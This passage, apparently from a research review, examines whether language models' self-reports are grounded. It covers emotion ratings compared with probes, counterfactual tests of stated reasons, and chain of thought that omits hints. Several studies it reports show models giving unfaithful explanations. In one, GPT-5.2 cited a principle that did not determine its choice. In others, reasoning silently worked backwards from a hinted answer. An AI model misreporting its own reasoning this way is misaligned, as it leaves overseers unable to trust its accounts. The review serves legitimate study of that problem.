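Even a real correlation would not show what the words mean. Lag-1 autocorrelation compares the lengths of neighbouring vectors, not their content. A process that returned to the same state every 50 tokens would show up at a lag of 50. It is even less clear why "mirror" should describe slow variation.

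The "shimmer" result has a different weakness. Steering could raise both activation variability and the number of "shimmer" words without either affecting the other, which would be causal bypassing. Dadfar lists "shimmer" among the words that stop matching activations when the model describes outside things, but gives no control figures for it.

### From a whole run to one sentence

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation between runs. If both quantities were normally distributed, a run with more "loop" words than average would have above-average autocorrelation about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak evidence about a single run and almost no evidence about any particular sentence in it. One of Dadfar's runs contains 11 "loop" words, and the correlation would be the same even if all 11 appeared where the autocorrelation was low.

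To learn about individual sentences, researchers would have to check whether autocorrelation is higher just before the model writes "loop" than elsewhere in the same answer. This test, which Dadfar names as future work, would also rule out explanations based on differences between runs, such as total length.

The words also depend heavily on the prompt. When Dadfar told Llama that it was only matching statistical patterns and had no inner life, the rate of introspective words fell from 13.8 to 10.5 per 1,000 characters. Relative to the spread between runs, steering changed the rate about half as much. An evaluator who reads "shimmer" in a report therefore needs to know how the prompt described the model before looking for a cause in its activations.

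### Rating a state from 0 to 9

If a model reports in numbers, researchers don't have to decide what "shimmer" means. Numbers can also carry information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, as the confidence ratings in Ferrara's OWMI may have done. Developers already collect numerical self-reports. For example, Anthropic's welfare assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews.

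Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes in eight models of 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with another model that played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They kept the questions and answers out of the continuing conversation. Instead of taking the digit the model wrote, they calculated the average digit it was inclined to write,

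rating = Σ i·p(i),

where p(i) is the probability of digit i. A model that gave 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40% would get a rating of 5.4.

To build each probe, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, adjusted for their spread, as a direction v. The probe score for an activation h is h·v. They computed this score over the model's last response before the rating question, and again at the token where the model began its answer to that question.

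Averaged over all 32 combinations of model and state, the probe's reading before the question explained only 1.0% of the variation in ratings, while its reading after the question explained 8.4%. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures.

Asking for a rating also changed the probe reading. Martorell and Bianchi found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations between readings at the start of the model's answer and at the start of its next response in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. Similarly, *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos 5, reports that emotion probes showed more joy and tranquility and less sadness and fear when the question came with an introduction from the company's welfare team.

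Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state changes it, but every question they used asked for a single digit, so the probes may have been responding to the kind of answer the model was about to write. A question about the length of the last response moved the probe readings just as far as a question about happiness, and on average all six kinds of question moved them in the same direction. A question in the same format that asked for a word or a full sentence would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a probe reading taken at the answer is a poor guide to the model's state before the question.

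### What steering did to the ratings

To test whether the ratings depend on the measured activations, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model along its own probe directions. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and the opposite way in two. The average change between negative and positive steering was 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states. In the two smallest LLaMA models, they also tried 20 random directions of the same length. The probe direction had a larger effect than all the random ones in four of eight cases. In the other four, the change could be a general response to disturbance.

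An experiment on LLaMA 3B varied when the steering took place. Steering from the rating question onwards changed the happiness rating by 0.47 points, about as much as steering throughout. Steering only the conversation before the question changed it by 0.01 points in the wrong direction, although the model could still attend to those earlier tokens. Earlier steering had a sizeable effect only on the focus rating, at 0.81 points out of 2.75. The ratings therefore depended mainly on activations during the question and answer.

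The results differed widely between models. The first two columns of figures below show how many standard deviations the happiness rating changed for each standard deviation of the probe score. The last column shows how much the rating changed under steering.

| Model | Before the question | After the question | Change under steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 0.05 | 0.28 | 5.28 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
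| LLaMA 8B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.08 | 0.36 | 2.52 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.18 | −0.08 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Ratings from Qwen 7B, LLaMA 3B and Gemma 4B followed the probe most closely after the question but moved least under steering. Gemma 12B's rating did not follow the probe at all, yet steering moved it by more than three points. Steering strengths differed between models, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Interest shows a similar pattern, but impulsivity does not. Even so, a high correlation clearly did not guarantee that the rating depended on the direction the probe was reading.

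Larger models were no better at reporting the state before the question, and longer conversations did not help either. Across conversations, the average correlation between the rating and the earlier probe reading was 0.13 at the first turn and 0.09 over the last four turns. The correlation with the later reading rose from 0.14 to 0.30.

The ratings were also not specific to the states they named. In only 9 of the 32 combinations did a rating follow the probe for the same state more closely than the other three probes, about as many as expected if the probes were shuffled. In LLaMA 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe (0.77) far more closely than the happiness probe (0.10). A model's rating of its own state also tended to rise and fall with its rating of the user's. A "7" for happiness may therefore depend on the model's activations without depending on the state the question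 names.

### What a probe reads

A rating and a probe can also disagree because the probe measures the wrong thing. Martorell and Bianchi trained their probes on responses written under instructions to be happy, sad and so on, and they concede that the probes may detect the emotion a response expresses rather than a state independent of that expression.

Probes detect more than emotional vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested six models on texts full of emotion words and on clinical vignettes that conveyed emotion only through the situation. Evidence from both kinds of text pointed to an early mechanism that detects whether a passage is emotional and a later one that classifies it as one of eight emotions. But the emotion in a vignette belongs to the person described, and even a probe that detected meaning perfectly would not show whose emotion it was.

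Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded the model's activations as it read stories about 171 emotions, and made a vector for each emotion by subtracting from its activations the average for the others. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that the main dimension of these vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive or negative each emotion is. It treats as a separate question whether that dimension plays the role in the model that pleasantness plays in an emotion. Martorell and Bianchi also cite the Claude study's finding that emotion probes follow the emotions of any character in the text. A high "sad" reading may therefore mean only that the user is sad.

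A further problem, which Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, is that a probe read at the start of the answer may partly detect the rating the network is computing at that token. That would explain why Qwen 7B's happiness rating followed the probe closely but barely moved when the researchers steered the model along the probe's direction.

These limits weaken any claim that a rating misreports how a model feels. They are less useful as a defense of the ratings, because a rating that does not follow even the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure of its mood under any of these interpretations.

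### Testing "overly intense"

Correlating a report's words with activations can suggest what an elaboration might refer to. Injection experiments don't test the phrase "overly intense," partly because nobody has settled which quantity it should match. Dadfar's "surge" result suggests the maximum norm as a candidate. But the same words also went with large activations in descriptions of ocean waves and financial markets, so the main risk is that writing about something intense may itself produce large activations, in which case the claim would cause the state it describes.

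Researchers could avoid this by measuring the norm before the answer starts. They could plant one concept at several strengths, keep only the answers that name it correctly, and count how often the model calls the thought intense. If it does so more often at higher strengths, that would support grounding, unless the same steering also makes the model describe a picture or music as more intense. If the word appears equally often at every strength, it is probably invented, at least as a description of strength. Researchers have no comparable quantity to vary for "calm and spacious", and a correlation across many reports could at most suggest one to try.

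## Reports about reasons, tested by changing the cause

Claims about reasons are easier to test than elaborations such as "overly intense", because a stated reason implies how the model would decide in other cases. Suppose a model rates a loan applicant as risky and explains that her income is low. If the explanation is right, raising her income and changing nothing else should make the model less likely to give that rating. If the rating stays the same at every income, the explanation is wrong. Anyone who can query the model can run this *counterfactual test*.

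In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this test. They had the model answer a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". The claim that the hint changed the answer is true if the model answers A with the hint and B without it, and false if it answers B both times.

The counterfactual test shows whether a claim is accurate, but not whether it is grounded. A model might cite low income because people usually do. Its claim would then be accurate only because the model happens to weigh income the way people do. Testing grounding is harder, because the researcher has to change how much income matters to the model, not just the question.

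### Predicting the next decision from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a counterfactual test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained them. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The similar cases came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, so they stayed realistic. The researchers scored explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

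NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₁ is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and A₀ is their accuracy without it. NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The numbers were indeed equal, but the stated principle did not determine its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly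 on the same question.

When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, and were not hiding a social bias.

The score is of limited use for judging a single claim because it applies to the whole explanation, which may contain a false claim next to a useful one. It also depends on which cases the researchers choose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers built the new questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model create the case itself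 by editing the input just enough to change its own prediction. A model that cannot do this has misidentified what its prediction depends on.

### Carrying the one

Some claims about reasons describe a procedure, and changing the input may not test those. A well-known example is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the circuits that produced the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. The model combined the two to get 95.

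No choice of numbers would have exposed the error, because both methods give the same answer when they work, so the researchers had to look inside the network. The explanation's claim about adding the ones roughly fits the path they found for the last digit, but its claim about carrying the 1 fits nothing they found.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. If so, the explanation is an ordinary case of overgeneration. The evidence is a short example from an older model, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it cannot completely rule out a carrying step elsewhere. Still, the example shows that a model can do a task well and describe a different method from the one it used.

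### Random preferences as known reasons

For most decisions, researchers do not know the real reasons in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving models reasons of their own choosing. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character preferred whichever option had the higher total,

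U = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

The models could not guess these weights from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not infer the weights by rereading their choices, because the researchers asked for choices and weights in separate conversations. To find the weights the models were using, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to new choices. These learned weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o-mini.

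| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further fine-tuning on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is a control. The original models' reports hardly matched the learned weights, so common sense explains little of the 0.54 and 0.50. The control was needed because the fine-tuned models did not learn their targets perfectly. Some common-sense preferences may have survived in their choices, which would have made a common-sense report partly right.

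For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The best comparable result for people is a correlation of about 0.80, from a study that also compared stated weights with choices.

### Five reported weights, checked one at a time

A correlation over hundreds of weights is weak evidence about any single weight. The table gives an invented example, using a hotel choice of the kind Atkinson and colleagues gave their models. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of the attribute. The last two columns show how often the model should pick the hotel with more of the attribute when two hotels are at opposite ends of that attribute's range and otherwise identical.

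| Attribute | Weight from choices | Reported weight | Picks "more", from choices | Picks "more", from report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to city centre | −100 | −90 | 1% | 1% |
| Room size | −40 | −45 | 12% | 10% |
| Guest rating | 70 | 75 | 97% | 98% |
| Noise level | 60 | −50 | 95% | 8% |
| Age of property | −5 | −60 | 44% | 5% |

The percentages come from the logistic formula p = σ(w/20), where w is the weight and 20 is an arbitrary constant that sets how consistent the model is. The first three reported weights pass the counterfactual test. The claim about noise has the wrong sign, since the model nearly always picks the noisier hotel. The claim about age fails because age barely affects the choice.

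The correlation between the two columns of weights is 0.71, almost as high as the trained GPT-4o models achieved over all their characters. An evaluator who saw only that number would not know that two of the five claims were wrong.

The three accurate claims are not equally good evidence of access either. Common sense could have produced the claims about location and guest rating, since most people want a central, well-rated hotel. It could also have produced both wrong claims, since most people want a quiet, modern one. But few people want a smaller room, so that claim is the most likely to be grounded. To help check this, a researcher could ask the original model for the same character's weights. If it also gave about −50 for noise and −60 for age, the wrong claims probably came from common sense and remained after fine-tuning. To test the claim about guest rating, a researcher could train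 another copy of the model with that one weight reversed. If that copy still reported favouring high ratings, the claim would be invented, even though it was accurate for the first copy.

### When training teaches the report separately

Reversing a weight would not completely settle the matter, because of the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe. Fine-tuning might change Macbeth's choices and separately store the fact that he likes low ceilings, which the model could then repeat in its report. Plunkett and colleagues accept this and take no position on whether their models introspect.

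They also tested 100 new characters who had not appeared in the training on choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. This seems to avoid the problem, because fine-tuning could not have stored facts about characters it never covered. Training on correct reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. But common sense is again a possible source of the reports, because it could shape the choices too. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100. So this experiment more or less rules out bypassing but not common sense, the reverse of the experiment with random weights.

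Bypassing occurs in practice. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities that researchers can overwrite exactly, such as the activation of one neuron on one word. They tested each model in two ways. In the natural test, the neuron kept the value that the text gave it. In the interventional test, they replaced that value and checked whether the report changed to match.

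After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports were accurate in the natural test but often failed the interventional one. Reports on late-layer neurons were no better than chance for words before the end of the text. The model had apparently learned to estimate the value from other information that usually goes with it, without reading the neuron. Reports on second-layer neurons were more accurate, with correlations as high as 0.86 when the word came late in the text.

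Tang's team then replaced values during training as well and trained the model to report the replacements. This fixed most of the bypassing and also made natural reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. A report has to pass both tests, because a model that gets only the replaced values right may be detecting an anomaly rather than reading the neuron's ordinary state.

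Nobody can overwrite "how much Macbeth cares about ceilings" as precisely as they can overwrite a neuron. But the result shows that training on correct reports can make a model more accurate without making its claims grounded, so the rise from about 0.5 to 0.75 may not reflect better grounding.

Guo and colleagues found more encouraging results with a different kind of training. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if they removed a hint, using labels that described its behaviour at the start. The training penalised changes to that behaviour, but it still drifted slightly, so some labels became outdated. If the model had only learned the labels, its explanations should have kept matching them. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The rate was 82% for moral judgments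 that could depend on whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role.

The researchers also copied activations from one question into another and measured, at each layer and token, how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changing behaviour, the correlation was 0.527, and the explanations matched the old labels better than the new behaviour. Simple bypassing cannot easily explain this pattern. But the model could be working out what it would answer without the hint and comparing the two answers. That would be a grounded forecast of its behaviour but would not require access to how the hint worked.

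### Attribution similarity

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require checking the report. They started with the early and late checkpoints of their 32-billion-parameter model. Only the late one reported its preferences accurately. They then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of both checkpoints, each for one new character. This gave them 32 matched pairs, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one.

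To find which parts of an adapter mattered for a task, they gradually turned the whole adapter up from off to on and divided the change in the model's predictions among its components. This gives one list of scores for choosing, c, and another for reporting, r. *Attribution similarity* is the cosine between them:

similarity = (c · r) / (|c||r|).

This measure is 1 if the two tasks rely on the same components in the same proportions, and 0 if their scores are unrelated. It averages 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36).

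In the models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. The inaccurate models may therefore have stored their preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them. To test this, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model whose reports had been inaccurate. Its reports became much more accurate.

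They also checked that the scores reflected real effects by keeping only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of its effect on the other task remained. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

The measure separates groups better than individual models. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate reporters and 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. The researchers treat a high score as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", a model whose claims are true but invented.

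The measure also does not distinguish grounded claims from invented ones in the same report. It gives one score for all five weights, so it could not have singled out the claim about noise in the hotel example. Scoring each attribute separately might work, if the network stores the weights separately enough.

### Asking what "could" and what "did" affect an answer

The wording of a question can decide whether a model reports a real cause or only a likely one. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small study of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked the models to estimate 30 quantities after mentioning a misleading figure. For example, one prompt mentioned that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the real number. People's estimates tend to move towards such a figure, which psychologists call an anchor.

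When asked to list anything that *could* bias their estimate, the models listed the anchor 100% of the time if they wrote the list before the estimate and 99.4% of the time if they wrote it afterwards. When asked what *actually changed* the estimate, they listed the anchor only 8.9% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. The anchor had a clear effect in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question, so the answers to the "could" question didn't show where it had mattered.

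The answers to "could" were accurate about estimates in general, because an anchor can bias an estimate. A model can learn this from text about anchoring, so it can give such an answer without access to how it reached its own estimate. The answer is misleading only if an evaluator reads it as a claim about what happened.

The answers to "did" carried some information about whether the estimate in the same trial had moved at least 15% towards the anchor, relative to the model's usual estimate without one.

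| | Listed the anchor as a cause | Did not list it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate moved | 10 | 14 |
| Estimate did not move | 15 | 321 |

The models listed the anchor in 41.7% of the trials where the estimate moved and 4.5% of those where it didn't. When a model claimed that the anchor had changed its answer, the claim was right in 10 of 25 cases. That 40% is far above the 7% of all trials in which the estimate moved, but most of the claims were still wrong.

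One reason to treat these figures carefully is that the study also changed its scoring rule between the two questions. For "did", it counted only explicit statements that the anchor had changed the estimate. When it rescored a sample of the "did" answers under the looser rule, they mentioned the anchor between 42% and 79% of the time, and no more often where the anchor had affected the estimate. In seven of the eight combinations with a clear effect, the model's typical answer was the anchor itself, as if it had treated the figure as a fact. The hostile reviewers whose objection led to the second question were AI agents, and no other group has repeated the study.

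Even a correct answer to the "did" question may not be grounded, because the model could infer it from the text. The anchor is in the prompt, and the model may have already written its estimate. A reader who saw 54 million in both places would draw the same conclusion. Researchers could check for this by showing the prompt and the estimate to another model and asking it the same question.

### When an explanation leaves out a cause

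An explanation can also fail by leaving out a cause that mattered. Many studies test for this in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They add a hint that changes the answer, then count the reasoning as unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual result in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning failed this test at least 80% of the time.

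They argue that the test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A network's computation is spread over many components, and any short description of it has to leave things out. If an omission is only a matter of selection, then a model that explains itself many times should sometimes mention the hint. They therefore sampled 128 pieces of reasoning for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned it:

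1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of samples that followed the hint, m is the number of those that mentioned it, and C counts the ways to choose k samples. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 samples for Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares marking the answer, extra samples hardly helped.

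The 90% figure could come from a model that rarely mentions the hint. A model that did so in only 13% of its samples would still do so at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but an evaluator who has a single explanation will usually not see the professor mentioned.

Their second argument is stronger. They found that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In an example Anthropic traced, Claude received a wrong hint about a hard calculation and worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it. Such reasoning depends on the hint without mentioning it. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a way to find where such an influence enters, by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and seeing how the final answers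 change.

An omission is therefore weak evidence about what produced the explanation, but the explanation's other claims can still be false. If the model writes that it chose an answer because of some calculation, when it worked backwards from the hint, that claim is false whether or not the claim itself depends on the hint.

### Showing that an explanation used an unnamed cause

The same problem is sharper in explanations written after the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that a domain expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When asked why they had chosen it, those models named the expert's opinion as a reason in 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

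Two accounts fit these omissions equally well. The computation that writes the explanation may build a plausible story from the answer alone, without using the expert's opinion. Or it may use the opinion without mentioning it, for instance by choosing arguments an expert might give. More transcripts would not help distinguish these accounts, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Eftekharizadeh argues that three common kinds of internal evidence are not enough without a matching control.

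| Evidence offered | Another explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the opinion's effect | They matter for writing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind and layer |
| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose a different option |
| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert chose | The information is there, but the explanation does not use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

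The proposed standard counts only the effect that remains after subtracting the control's effect. For the main test, the effect must also be clearly different from zero, the control must reproduce less than half of it, and the control's own effect must be close to zero. The researcher fixed these rules before looking at the test data.

The scrambled control mattered most in Llama-3.2-3B. A direction in that model's activations predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.95, and removing it changed how the explanation was likely to begin. This change was only about 0.28% as large as the change from altering the expert's choice itself, but it was clearly larger than the change from removing a random direction with similar geometry. However, removing directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting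 procedure, not from the expert's opinion. Copying activations also failed its control, because activations from a run with a different expert choice moved the explanation just as far.

None of the three main models met the standard. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the models' explanations used the opinion. The opinion might still have influenced them by a route that nobody tested. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard in one test, but the intervention changed its activations about 3 to 12 times as much as the controls did, which could explain the result by itself. The test also changed both which option the expert chose and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

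The same standard applies to the more positive results. Guo's team copied activations between questions that had the same hint but different content, so part of the correlation of 0.89 may reflect how the model reads any question. A control would copy activations from a different question on which the hint has the same effect. The explanation should then stay the same. For attribution similarity, the control would compare the components behind one character's choices with those behind reports about another character. If the similarity were just as high, the model would be using the shared components for the task in general, and the similarity would not show that a report about Macbeth depends on Macbeth's preferences.

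## Consistency checks and comparison with outside observers

Eftekharizadeh's proposed controls require access to a model's activations, which most outside evaluators of commercial models do not have. These evaluators can still repeat a question under different conditions and check whether the report changes when it should. They can also ask an outsider, either a person or another model, to guess the right report. Both checks require few resources, but neither measures the model's internal state, so they can rarely show by themselves that a claim is grounded.

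### The semantic invariance test

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that they did not know was impossible. They had to submit data to a validator that rejected every submission, each time with a new requirement. With every action, they had to write a short label for their current state, such as "frustrated", and rate how aversive it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

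Each model also had a second tool. In half of the main runs, it was described as resetting the model's processing to baseline and was recommended for "elevated processing strain". In the other half, it only checked whether the system was running. Neither version changed the task, so a rating that reflected the model's progress should not have fallen after a reset. Szeider calls this requirement *semantic invariance*, meaning that a report should stay the same when only the suggestions in the context change.

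No model succeeded at the task, but all four gave lower ratings after a reset. The table compares the rating a model gave when it called each tool with the rating it gave at its next action.

| Model | Change after the relief tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

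The comparison is complicated because the models chose when to call the tools. The relief tool's description recommends it for high strain, so models may have called it mostly when their ratings were at a peak and the next rating would probably have been lower anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to call the status tool, but that tool's description does not mention strain. Comparing whole sessions avoids most of this problem. Opus 4.5's average rating rose by 1.60 points between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth in runs with the status tool, and by 0.65 in runs with the relief tool. The difference was in the same direction for the other three models, though only slight for Gemini.

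Szeider then tested the tool's description and the message it returned separately. The relief description with a plainer message lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the full version (1.17). The relief message with a plainer description lowered them in every model except GPT-5.1, but that description still offered a "fresh start", so this condition also contained some suggestion. In a final version, Szeider told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell after a reset, while Opus 4.5 never used the tool and GPT-5.1 rarely did.

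The labels changed less than the ratings. Positive labels such as "hopeful" rose from 34.5% before a reset to 39.4% after it, and negative labels fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. These changes could easily be due to chance. A rating can therefore fail the test when a label in the same report does not clearly fail it, although sorting the labels into three groups would hide small shifts.

### Two explanations for the lower ratings

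Szeider offers two explanations. The model's internal state may not have changed in any relevant way, in which case the model invented a rating that suited the story of a reset. Or the description may have changed the model's processing, and the rating reflected that change, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain. The rating would then be grounded, but in a state that a tool's description can alter, so under either explanation it is a bad guide to how the task is going.

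Szeider held the task fixed, but any new text in the context changes a model's activations, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need a separate measure of the state before the model gives its rating. Martorell and Bianchi's difficulties with emotion probes show that such a measure is hard to build.

Passing the test would prove even less, since a model that gave a rating of 4 at every step would pass. The test needs to be paired with a second one in which the report should change, such as one where the validator begins to accept submissions halfway through. If the rating fell then, but not after an empty promise of relief, it would at least follow the task. It still might not depend on any internal state, because the model could work out its progress from the transcript.

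### Misleading examples about a named intervention

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) describes a consistency test that changes the evidence in the prompt instead of the suggestions in a tool. The researchers made steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each steered model 20 versions of "How do you feel right now?" and saved the answers. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model to predict what it would answer under a named kind of steering, such as joy. In the main condition, the prompt also contained four unlabeled answers the model had given under a different kind of steering, such as anger.

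A model that knew how joy steering affects it should have ignored the anger examples. The researchers measured how far it followed them with a score called *source pull*,

Δ = S(R, Y₁) − S(R, Y₂),

where R is the model's prediction, Y₁ is its real answer under the steering used for the examples, Y₂ is its real answer under the named steering, and S measures word overlap from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prediction was closer to the wrong answer.

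| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong steering, no label | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong steering, correctly labelled | −0.001 | −0.017 | +0.004 |
| Wrong steering, labelled as the named one | −0.007 | +0.026 | +0.033 |

Unlabelled examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answer, and with eight examples the pull reached +0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and +0.18 in Llama. Labelling the examples correctly brought the pull close to zero. The models were therefore using the examples as evidence and giving them less weight when the prompt identified them as irrelevant, as a person with no better information might.

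The first row shows that, even without examples, the models' predictions barely resembled what they wrote under steering. A perfect prediction would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model. The models therefore had almost no self-knowledge for the misleading examples to displace. The scoring left out common emotion words, so it measured similarity in the rest of the vocabulary.

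The result is also limited because the model was not steered when it made its prediction. It had no joy vector in its activations to report, and could only predict how it would behave if steered. The result is therefore not evidence against reports like those of Claude Opus 4.1, which named vectors that were present while it answered.

### Why accuracy in one prompt cannot identify the mechanism

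The same paper also makes a general argument that does not depend on these results. Suppose a model's reports do depend on its internal state. A researcher plants one state, tries many prompts, and records how often the model gives each answer to each prompt. She then builds a second system that looks up the prompt in her records and picks an answer at random, with the recorded frequencies. This system will be exactly as accurate as the model, although it never reads an internal state.

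The paper writes the two mechanisms as

R = g(H, C, D, ε) and R = φ(C, D, I, η),

where R is the report, H is the internal state, C is the rest of the prompt, D is the set of examples, I is the name of the intervention, and ε and η are random noise. Only the first mechanism uses H. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change H while leaving the prompt alone, because then only the first system's answers will change.

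The argument is sound, but it also limits the paper's own test. The second system gives the right proportions for every set of examples, so changing the examples would not expose it. A model could also write what people usually say about joy regardless of the examples, and its report would not shift with them. Varying the prompt can catch reports that depend on whatever evidence is nearby, but it cannot show that the remaining reports are grounded. The paper therefore recommends both kinds of change.

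Concept injection already changes the model's internal state, but researchers usually score it under one or two prompts. A stronger test would inject "ocean" and precede the question with examples in which the model had named "bread". If the model still named the ocean, and named a volcano when researchers injected "volcano" instead, neither the examples nor a stock answer could explain its report.

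### Why agreement across repeated samples is weak evidence

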